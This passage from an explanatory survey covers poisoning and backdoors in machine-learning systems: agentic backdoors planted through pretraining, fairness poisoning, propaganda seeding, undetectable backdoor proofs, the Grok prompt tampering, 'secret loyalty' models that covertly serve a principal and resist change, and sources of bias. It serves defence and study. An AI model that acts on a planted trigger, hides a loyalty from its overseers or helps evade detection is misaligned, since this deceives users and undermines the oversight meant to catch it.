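The figure of 250 is widely repeated, often without the detail that the planted behaviour was producing gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor, one that would make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to post-train the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

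The backdoor survived all three stages of post-training. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model produced the command in 50.9% of single attempts. Given 32 attempts per prompt, it produced the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. A trigger made of rare characters was much less effective, working on 10.5% of prompts with the largest model.

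All five runs with 250 documents scored zero. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts.

This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the experiments differ in several ways. Reproducing an exact command is harder than producing gibberish. Hu and colleagues also report these low-count results only after post-training, so it is unclear whether the models never learned the backdoor or lost it later. The documents also differed in length. Those 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held around 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used.

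Another pair of runs fits less well with a constant count. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens produced the command on 20.8% of prompts, while a 4-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens produced it on only 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, and results in this experiment varied a lot with the random seed, so the difference may be noise. But it suggests that the amount of clean data could still matter for complicated behaviours.

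*SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden actions in an agent through fine-tuning, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The threshold therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour being planted, so a developer can't treat 250 poisoned documents as a fixed cutoff between safe and unsafe data.

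Attacks that simply make a model worse follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when someone corrupts a share ε of its training data. The relative rise was approximately

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. If a is 1, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by 100. If a is 0.5, it cuts the damage by only 10. Either way the share matters, so more clean data helps.

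Their simplified mathematical model also suggests why dilution sometimes works badly. Clean examples outweigh the poison when many of them bear on a given thing the model has to learn, but when only a few do, a single poisoned example can distort that part of the model. A backdoor trigger is an extreme case, with no clean examples at all. Applying this explanation to real language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave for future work, but it fits the Paris example well.

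### Poisoning aimed at fairness

An attacker may want a model to treat one group worse even when no trigger is present. Suppose several employers train a hiring model on 50,000 pooled old applications, including 1,000 from members of group B with two years' experience. Recruiters invited 600 of these applicants to interview and rejected 400. A simple model that follows the majority decision would invite all such applicants.

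An outsider now adds 201 false rejections to the pool, all for members of group B with two years' experience. The pool then contains 600 invitations and 601 rejections for such applicants, so the model rejects them all. On the original 50,000 applications, it now disagrees with the recruiters about 600 of these people instead of 400, which raises its overall error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss that, but one who compares selection rates by group would probably notice, because a whole category of group B applicants has gone from acceptance to rejection.

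Here the clean data contradicts the poisoned data, so the number of false records the attacker needs grows with the pool instead of staying nearly constant. If the pool held 10,000 such applicants with the same split, the attacker would need 2,001 false records.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo developed an early attack of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Their method searched for training examples that widen the gap between groups. It worked both when the attacker had full access to the target model and when they designed the poisoned examples on a substitute model, much as adversarial examples transfer between models.

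In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020), Chang and colleagues later showed that poisoning could reduce accuracy more in models trained to satisfy a fairness constraint than in unconstrained models. A constraint that gives a small group the same importance as a large one also gives more influence to each record from the small group, including false ones. This is a reason to check where the small group's records came from, but not a good reason to drop the constraint.

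### Seeding the web with slanted text

Propagandists may also try to change what chatbots say about politics. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network's operators want to influence language models.

They could do so in two ways. A chatbot that searches the web may find and repeat a Pravda article that played no part in its training. DFRLab cites earlier investigations that found this happening. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack on a system that looks up documents before answering, in which just five malicious documents per question succeeded more than 90% of the time. But the operator can block an offending website as soon as someone identifies it.

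Propaganda can also enter a model through its training data, and blocking a website later doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. The web archive Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab tested whether propaganda gets from the archive into a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the archive had captured it at least 17 times that year. The model completed the text almost word for word.

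Other tests failed. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its articles. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, were archived without their text because it loads through scripts that the crawler doesn't run. Most of Pravda's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023, so DFRLab couldn't test them.

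DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, which is fair if it means that the archive contains propaganda and at least one model memorised some. But RT is a large broadcaster with human readers, so a model's memorising its article is little evidence of whether deliberate seeding works. A model that can complete the article from its first sentence might still not support the article's position when a user asks about Ukraine.

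Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoning could cause something like a change of opinion in a model. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. For the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 63.7%, and poisoning 0.1% raised it to 71.5%.

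Most of the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the models on clean chat data. In the largest model, the 19-point shift from the heavier poisoning shrank to under 3 points. Smaller models kept more of the effect. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, which survived post-training better in larger models. One possible reason is that chat training affects how a model answers ordinary questions but rarely changes what it does after an unusual trigger.

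There is good evidence that slanted text reaches training sets and shifts models before post-training, but much weaker evidence that its effect on the weights has changed the political views in a finished chatbot's answers. The risk may be greater in languages with less text online, where the same number of articles makes up a larger share of the training text on a subject.

### How far filtering helps

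One objection is that most poison never gets through, because developers remove spam, delete duplicates and choose their sources rather than training on raw web pages. Graf and colleagues' figures partly support this, since the filters rejected about 95% of the pages carrying their comments.

But the filters were assessing the quality of whole pages, not detecting poison. A short comment rarely changes a page's quality, so they passed 7.2% of pages with the original comments, not much more than the 5.5% with planted ones. If attackers need a fixed number of documents, a filter that lets through one page in 18 means they must post 18 times as much. That is considerably more work, but automated posting may make it manageable. If an attacker placed 100,000 pages in the crawl, a filter would have to remove more than 99.75% of them to leave fewer than 250.

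Removing duplicates has a similar limit. It made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, which compared whole documents, and the same comment posted on two websites appears in two different documents. It should help more against a single article that the archive has captured many times. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the poison in strange-looking strings but preserved about two-thirds of the slanted claims, which read like normal prose.

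Excluding known bad sources works well and takes little computing time. For *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to the Pravda network, using 1,482 hours of processor time, which a hundred processors could complete in less than a day. A list of bad domains doesn't stop poisoned comments on respectable websites, however, so Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. Filters that look for harmful content can also fail, because some traits can pass into a model through data that looks innocuous.

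Publishing the data pipeline involves much the same trade-off as publishing a model's weights. Attackers can test their text against public filters before they post it, but Graf and colleagues could measure the weakness only because the makers of Dolma 3 had published their filters.

After training, inspecting the weights does little to reveal what the filters missed. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of the clean model on general benchmarks at every model size, and they almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring agents' actions as well as their training data, for example by limiting what an agent can do and asking a person to confirm risky commands. *SilentCall* tested a series of automatic checks on each action its agents took. The checks caught every hidden action in the test and wrongly flagged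 1.73% of legitimate ones, adding about half a second per action. Such checks suit backdoors that have to run a command, but not one that makes a chatbot slightly favour a company, because there is no single action to block.

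## Exploitation from inside by those who train, supply or run the system

Outsiders who poison training data can't be sure that their text will get past the filters or that its effects will survive later training. Insiders avoid much of that uncertainty. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists public datasets as terrorists' means of access, whereas insiders have direct access to training infrastructure and data. An insider might be motivated by ideology or a personal grievance, or recruited by a foreign state, and is limited mainly by their own access and skills.

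What insiders can change depends on their role. The vendor that trains a hiring model can change its weights. The employer that runs the model usually can't, but it chooses the cutoff score and which parts of an application the model receives. The operator of a chatbot writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. An employee of one of these companies may be able to make the same changes without permission.

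An altered system behaves the same whether or not the change was authorized, but authorization affects who will look for the change. A company has good reason to search its records for a rogue employee's edit, but little reason to expose one that its managers ordered.

### The 2022 proof of undetectable backdoors

A bank that lacks the skill or the computers to train a loan model can pay another company to do it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether the bank could verify what it had bought. In their example, the supplier delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, then sells loan applicants instructions for changing a few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves them.

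This backdoor is more flexible than one with a fixed trigger phrase, because whoever holds the secret key can slightly alter any application to get the answer they want.

To define undetectability, imagine a test that examines a model and either flags it as backdoored or doesn't. The test's advantage is

advantage = | P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honest model) |

where an honest model is one that comes from the normal training procedure. A test that flags 90% of backdoored models sounds good, but if it also flags 90% of honest ones, its advantage is zero and it is useless. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any such power as the backdoor's security setting, roughly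 the length of its key, increases.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in the black-box version of their result that a supplier can add such a backdoor to any classifier. They assume that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as nearly all cryptography assumes. Without the key, no one can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so the bank's accuracy tests and selection rates will look normal. An auditor who intercepts several altered applications still can't produce a new one.

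According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, someone who inspected a model's internals might be able to detect this first kind of backdoor, but still couldn't reconstruct the mechanism that controls it.

In the white-box version, the test receives everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of single-hidden-layer network that rely on random weights. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Disclosing those numbers later doesn't expose the backdoor, because no efficient test can distinguish them from ordinary random ones.

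The proof for the first network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on closely related assumptions. The proof for the second assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. This is the problem of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

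These results also limit what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method normally produces models with no adversarial examples, but a supplier can use it to plant an undetectable backdoor. The supplier can then deliver a model that has an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one.

### Backdoors that unlimited testing would miss

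The 2022 proofs rule out only efficient tests, so a defender with unlimited computing time might still succeed. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, closed off that possibility for one class of deep networks. Their backdoors are statistically undetectable, which means that the advantage of any test, however long it runs, stays below a small bound ε. Ignoring slowly growing factors,

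ε ≈ √(m/n)

where n is the number of values in the input and m is the smaller number to which the network's first layer compresses them. Compressing a million values to 100 gives an ε of about 1%. A test that flags 5% of honest models could then flag at most about 6% of backdoored ones.

This backdoor lets the supplier find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, the reverse of the adversarial examples described earlier. It could cause false matches in a system that compares images. In a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing. Its outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and a backdoored version of that picture were much closer together than its outputs for two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

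Honestly trained models of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs. The supplier's only advantage is knowing how to find them, which no one else can feasibly do under standard cryptographic assumptions. So even a defender who searched every input and found a pair couldn't conclude that the supplier had planted it.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, for one of the 2022 white-box backdoors, someone without the key can efficiently create stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no real advantage over other attackers.

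### Which models the proofs cover

The 2026 theorem has three conditions. The network's first layer must consist of random weights that training never changes. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs by more than a limited factor. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, which digital images already are.

The theorem's condition on the first layer excludes most current systems, including ordinary large language models, because training normally adjusts every layer of a deep network. According to Quanta Magazine, this could erase a pattern hidden in the starting weights. Bogdanov and colleagues discuss a 2024 extension to some language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far too inefficient for practical use, and even the honest models must contain scrambled programs. Other constructions from 2026 target more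 realistic image classifiers but have weaker guarantees.

An attacker who can only poison training data probably can't achieve the same secrecy. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor in which a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and assumes that the model gets information about the rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. To install the backdoor, the training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor.

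Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which a customer who suspects nothing won't have. It doesn't apply to people who can choose the random numbers used in training or write weights directly. They are mostly insiders, so the best-hidden backdoors known so far require roughly a supplier's access.

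### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

In a simple version, the right answer is always three times the input, and a supplier's model gives it for almost every input but has a planted error at 40. To avoid the planted error, the customer splits 40 at random into two numbers, say 17 and 23, asks the model about each, and adds the answers, 51 and 69, to get 120. The customer repeats this with other random splits and takes the most common total, so an occasional wrong answer has little effect.

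The method needs only black-box access, and the customer doesn't have to trust the supplier. But the true answers must follow, at least approximately, a suitable mathematical form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give proofs for linear and polynomial functions and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. A simple credit rule might come close to one of these, but the right answers to open-ended chatbot questions probably don't. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

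Simpler remedies are less reliable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a supplier can make the black-box backdoors they designed survive if the customer trains the model a little further. Adding random noise to each input can work if the noise is large compared with the alterations that trigger the backdoor, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can plan for larger alterations.

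Removing a backdoor also leaves the customer none the wiser about the supplier, who may be selling the same model to other banks.

### Masking a deliberate bias

An insider who wants to discriminate may not need a hidden mechanism, because learned systems often pick up biases by accident. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines how data mining can produce discrimination, including deliberate discrimination that looks unintended. Barocas and Selbst called this "masking" in testimony to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

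Someone who runs a system can hide deliberate discrimination by using a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait such as race. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would leave their jobs, found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors but left it out because residential segregation can make distance a proxy for race. A prejudiced employer could keep commuting distance precisely because it is a proxy for race. If anyone complained, the employer could truthfully say that people with long commutes tend to quit.

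An insider can also bias a system by choosing its training data, without falsifying any records. *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, suggests that attackers could use existing datasets they know are biased and retain plausible deniability.

Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, argued that masking deserved less attention than unintentional discrimination, because intentional discrimination was already so hard to prove that employers would gain little from a complex and costly way to hide it. The argument about cost is probably weaker now, since an analyst can cheaply train and compare many versions of a small hiring model. But unintentional discrimination needs no planning, so it may well remain more common.

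### Why weights can't settle intent

An employer might have old hiring records from five periods. An analyst could train a model on the third period because its records are the most complete. Alternatively, the analyst could train a model on each period and choose the third because it produces the lowest selection rate for group B. If the training code and random seed are also the same, the final weights will be identical in both cases.

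The argument about what a test can reveal is then short:

1. A test of the model works from its weights, or from outputs that those weights produce.
2. The weights are identical in the two histories.
3. So every test gives the same results in both, or the same probabilities of each result if the test involves chance.
4. The results therefore can't show which history occurred.

The tests can still measure the bias, which is just as bad for group B's applicants whether or not anyone intended it. To find out whether it was deliberate, an investigator needs evidence from outside the model, most obviously its provenance, the record of where the data and weights came from and what people did to them.

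The weights may still be circumstantial evidence, because some models are more likely to result from bad intentions than others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of intent after seeing the model = odds before × P(this model if deliberate) / P(this model if accidental)

Suppose the odds that the analyst is prejudiced start at 1 to 99. If a prejudiced analyst would always choose the third period and an innocent one would choose it one time in five, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the odds become 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. If an innocent analyst would also always choose the third period, the ratio is 1 and the model gives the investigator no reason to change the odds.

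A log of the five training runs could provide far more evidence, perhaps showing that the analyst compared group B's selection rates before choosing the run with the worst rate. The comparison alone proves little, because an analyst trying to avoid bias would make it too. The choice that followed, along with any messages explaining it, is the incriminating evidence.

The same reasoning applies to the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues. Honest and dishonest suppliers deliver statistically almost identical models, but the dishonest supplier has kept a secret.

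A record of how a model was trained helps only if the suspected party couldn't have forged it. Even truthful disclosure isn't enough, because a supplier that chose the random numbers used in training to plant a backdoor can disclose those same numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers instead, or that several parties, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. The supplier could then give a mathematical proof that it had run the agreed training procedure. Producing this proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The proof also helps only if the customer knows what procedure to ask for, and a bank that hires a supplier for its expertise usually doesn't.

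### The Grok incidents

Tampering with a model's instructions is often easier to trace than tampering with its weights. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user asking about a baseball player's salary and getting a reply that discussed the supposed genocide and a South African anti-apartheid song.

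After ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the change bypassed its code review process for prompts.

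People noticed the change quickly because the answers were obviously out of place. xAI could trace it because the cause was an edit to readable text, and the company knew when the edit had happened. It could also reverse the edit without retraining the model. A prompt that slanted only the answers to questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer, but anyone who thought to check could have read it just as easily.

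Outsiders could verify much less. Many of the replies were deleted within hours, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI later published Grok's system prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). People can inspect these instructions but must trust that the published version is the one in use.

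The claim that the change was unauthorised also rests on xAI's word, and the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February. The edited prompt doesn't show whether the change was authorised, because it would have had the same effect if a manager had approved it. An independent investigator would need the access logs and approval records.

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. They could see this because Grok displayed the searches it ran. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of its own origins.

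Users could trace the behaviour through the displayed searches, but the searches didn't show what had caused it. If xAI's explanation is right, there was no rogue edit, and the tendency came from what the model had learned about who made it. If Grok had learned Musk's opinions during training and repeated them without searching, users would have had much less evidence of where its answers came from.

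### Secret loyalties

Some researchers worry that an insider could deliberately build in a stronger version of the behaviour people saw in Grok 4 in July. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that trained the model. Kwon and colleagues add in their summary of the paper that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, so Grok 4's behaviour wouldn't count if xAI's account is correct.

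The narrowest form of secret loyalty is much like an ordinary backdoor, with a fixed trigger and a fixed action. A model with the broadest form would look for opportunities to help its principal in every conversation and use its own judgement about how to do so.

Kwon and colleagues argue that technical researchers should prioritise this threat. If a developer openly tells its model to favour someone, customers can object or go elsewhere, but they can't respond to a loyalty they don't know about. There is some evidence that such loyalties can stay hidden. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to have a narrow loyalty to a politician. Black-box audits mostly failed to detect it, although checks of the training data detected it.

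An insider might also tamper with the systems meant to catch a disloyal model. In an experiment cited in the summary, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend strict limits on access to training systems, even for executives, and suggest that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their evaluation tools from independent sources.

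The likelihood of a catastrophic secret loyalty is much less clear. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that three conditions must hold at once: the insider can train the intended loyalty, the model can conceal it, and the model is capable and widely used enough to do serious damage.

An insider's attempt to train a hidden loyalty into a model could fail because models sometimes generalise in unexpected ways. In one experiment Banerjee describes, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models also began producing text that endorsed violence and called for AIs to enslave humans. An insider who tried to plant a subtle sympathy for one government might end up with a model that generated praise for dictators in general, which people would notice. But Banerjee doubts that this will stop attackers for long, because the loyalties researchers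 have planted so far worked as intended.

But those experiments tested fairly simple behaviour. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* emphasises the gap between subtly favouring someone and reasoning strategically on their behalf. A model that encourages users, in narrow circumstances, to support a politician is weak evidence that an insider could create a model that plans for years to put that politician in power.

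Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do most AI research, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps train. The loyalty would have to survive months of further training, and the model might need to resist attempts to change it. These predictions depend on one another, and Banerjee offers little direct evidence for several of them.

Banerjee also thinks secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful goals that arise by accident. Defenders can plant loyalties in their own test models and study the traces they leave. Different companies' models are unlikely to serve the same principal, so the models can check each other's work, although this helps less if one company gets far ahead. The list of plausible principals is also fairly short. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every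 technical insider with access to training infrastructure.

Banerjee also proposes monitoring what people ask automated AI researchers to do, because an attacker would probably have to give the instructions in plain language. That could catch an ordinary employee, but the insiders Banerjee worries about most are senior executives and technical leads, partly because they can bypass security and monitoring. They could presumably bypass this monitoring too, unless someone outside their control keeps the logs.

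## Why one bias can have several sources

An investigator who can't establish whether a bias was deliberate may still find out what produced it. A source of a bias is anything that would change the bias if someone changed it, so the direct way to find one is to make a change and measure the bias again. Suppose a hiring model selects a smaller share of group B than of group A, and an analyst suspects that the training data contains too few applications from group B. She can add more, retrain the model with everything else the same, and see whether the gap narrows.

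Existing data usually isn't enough to identify the source of a bias. In a 2020 commentary that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus give the example of a dataset that records who obtained a work visa. An applicant's country influences both their religion and the decision, so the records could look the same whether or not religion also influences the decision directly. To choose between the two explanations, researchers need experiments, expert knowledge or explicit assumptions. They could show health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. But few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

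Opacity limits which experiments people can run. Someone with black-box access to the hiring model can change the name on an application but not the training labels. The developer can change both, but retraining a large model for every suspected source may be too expensive. This is one reason researchers try to estimate the influence of training examples without retraining.

### Seven places to look

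A bias can begin in the world the data records. A lender may have accurate records of who repaid their loans, but repayment depends on income, so unequal pay and employment affect the resulting credit scores. Text also reflects the leanings of the people who write it. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) measured political leanings on 15 topics in C4, a web corpus behind several large language models. It found progressive leanings on subjects such as abortion and gender equality, a rough balance on economic subjects, and evidence that such leanings can pass into models' answers. However, language models did the annotation, so some of the measured slant could come from those models.

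Sampling determines which parts of the world enter the dataset. *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (Hooker, 2021) cites research showing that facial-analysis datasets contain mostly lighter-skinned people and that models make far more errors on darker-skinned women. The C4 example could also belong here, since people who publish on the web aren't a random sample of the population.

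Labels can be wrong in ways that differ between groups. Arrest records, for example, count only the crimes that police noticed, and police watch some groups more closely than others. Supervisors' prejudices may also affect how they rate employees.

The choice of target is a separate source of bias, because even accurate labels can measure the wrong thing. An employer could train a model to predict who will get an interview, who will stay for two years, or who will sell the most. Each choice may favour different applicants.

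The training objective can also contribute to bias, because an ordinary loss averages over everyone. Suppose 950 applicants belong to group A and 50 to group B, and a change to the model's weights would lower the error rate by 1 percentage point in group A and raise it by 10 points in group B. On average, the model would make 9.5 fewer mistakes in group A and 5 more in group B, so the overall error would fall and training would tend to favour the change. If the objective gave the two groups equal weight, the same change would score worse.

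Chance is a source too when a different random seed would have changed the bias.

Finally, people can use the same recommendation differently for different groups, which examining the model alone would miss. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (…and what it is not)* (2021) describes research on Kentucky judges, who were more likely to override a recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white.

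### The health-care algorithm

Researchers have rarely traced a bias in a widely used commercial system to its source. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did so in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients with complex health needs for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

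The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure health needs equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

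Obermeyer and colleagues examined how this affected access to the programme by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their health needs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

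That pattern fits the explanation but doesn't test it. To test it, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the target. For each model, the table shows results for the highest-scoring 3% of patients kept out of training.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
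| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while the models' ability to identify expensive or sick patients changed much less. By the definition above, the choice of target was a source of the bias. Someone comparing the models only on overall performance would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

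The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors did little to correct the scores, though in principle they could have. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues interpret the observed figure as a small correction by doctors, but its difference from random choice could easily be due to chance (they report P = 0.83).

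The researchers could do this investigation because they had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew what it predicted, and could link each patient to later costs and medical records. Researchers without this information can often document a disparity from outside but have to guess at its mechanism. The analysis didn't depend on reading the algorithm's weights, which alone couldn't have shown that Black patients receive less care for the same illness, since that is a fact about the health system.

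Finding this source didn't rule out others. Black patients may have lower costs because of poverty, transport problems, discrimination by doctors or mistrust of them. If equally sick patients received equal care, cost would be a much better measure of need, and using it as the target would cause less bias. Unequal care is therefore also a source, although a software company can change its target far more easily than the health system.

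### Noise, statistical bias and variance

A model can have the right target and still predict it less accurately for one group than for another. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides such a gap into parts that need different remedies. The method is easiest to follow with squared loss, the square of the difference between a prediction and the outcome. If a model gives a patient a 70% chance of falling ill and she does, the loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

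The expected loss for a group has three components:

- **Noise** is the loss that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available inputs. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes.
- **Statistical bias** is the squared distance between that best prediction and the average prediction the training method would make over many possible training sets. A straight line fitted to a curve has statistical bias however much data the builder collects.
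- **Variance** is the average squared distance between individual models' predictions and their own average. It is high when the result depends heavily on which examples happened to be in the training set.

Suppose that half of all patients with a certain record fall ill, so the best prediction is 0.5. One training set produces a model that predicts 0.4, and an equally likely one produces a model that predicts 0.8. Noise is 0.5² = 0.25, because either outcome is 0.5 away from the best prediction. The average prediction is 0.6, so statistical bias is 0.1² = 0.01. Each model is 0.2 from the average prediction, so variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 0.30, which equals the average squared loss of the two models.

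For two groups, the gap in expected loss is

gap = | (N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B) |

where N is noise, B is statistical bias and V is variance. Now suppose a model's loss is 0.13 for group A and 0.20 for group B. The same gap of 0.07 could arise in very different ways. The last column below supposes that the builder collects ten times as much data of the same kind and that variance falls to a tenth of its original size.

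| Case | Group | Noise | Statistical bias | Variance | Loss | Loss with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap all in variance | A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.112 |
| Gap all in variance | B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.119 |
| Gap all in noise | A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.112 |
| Gap all in noise | B | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.182 |

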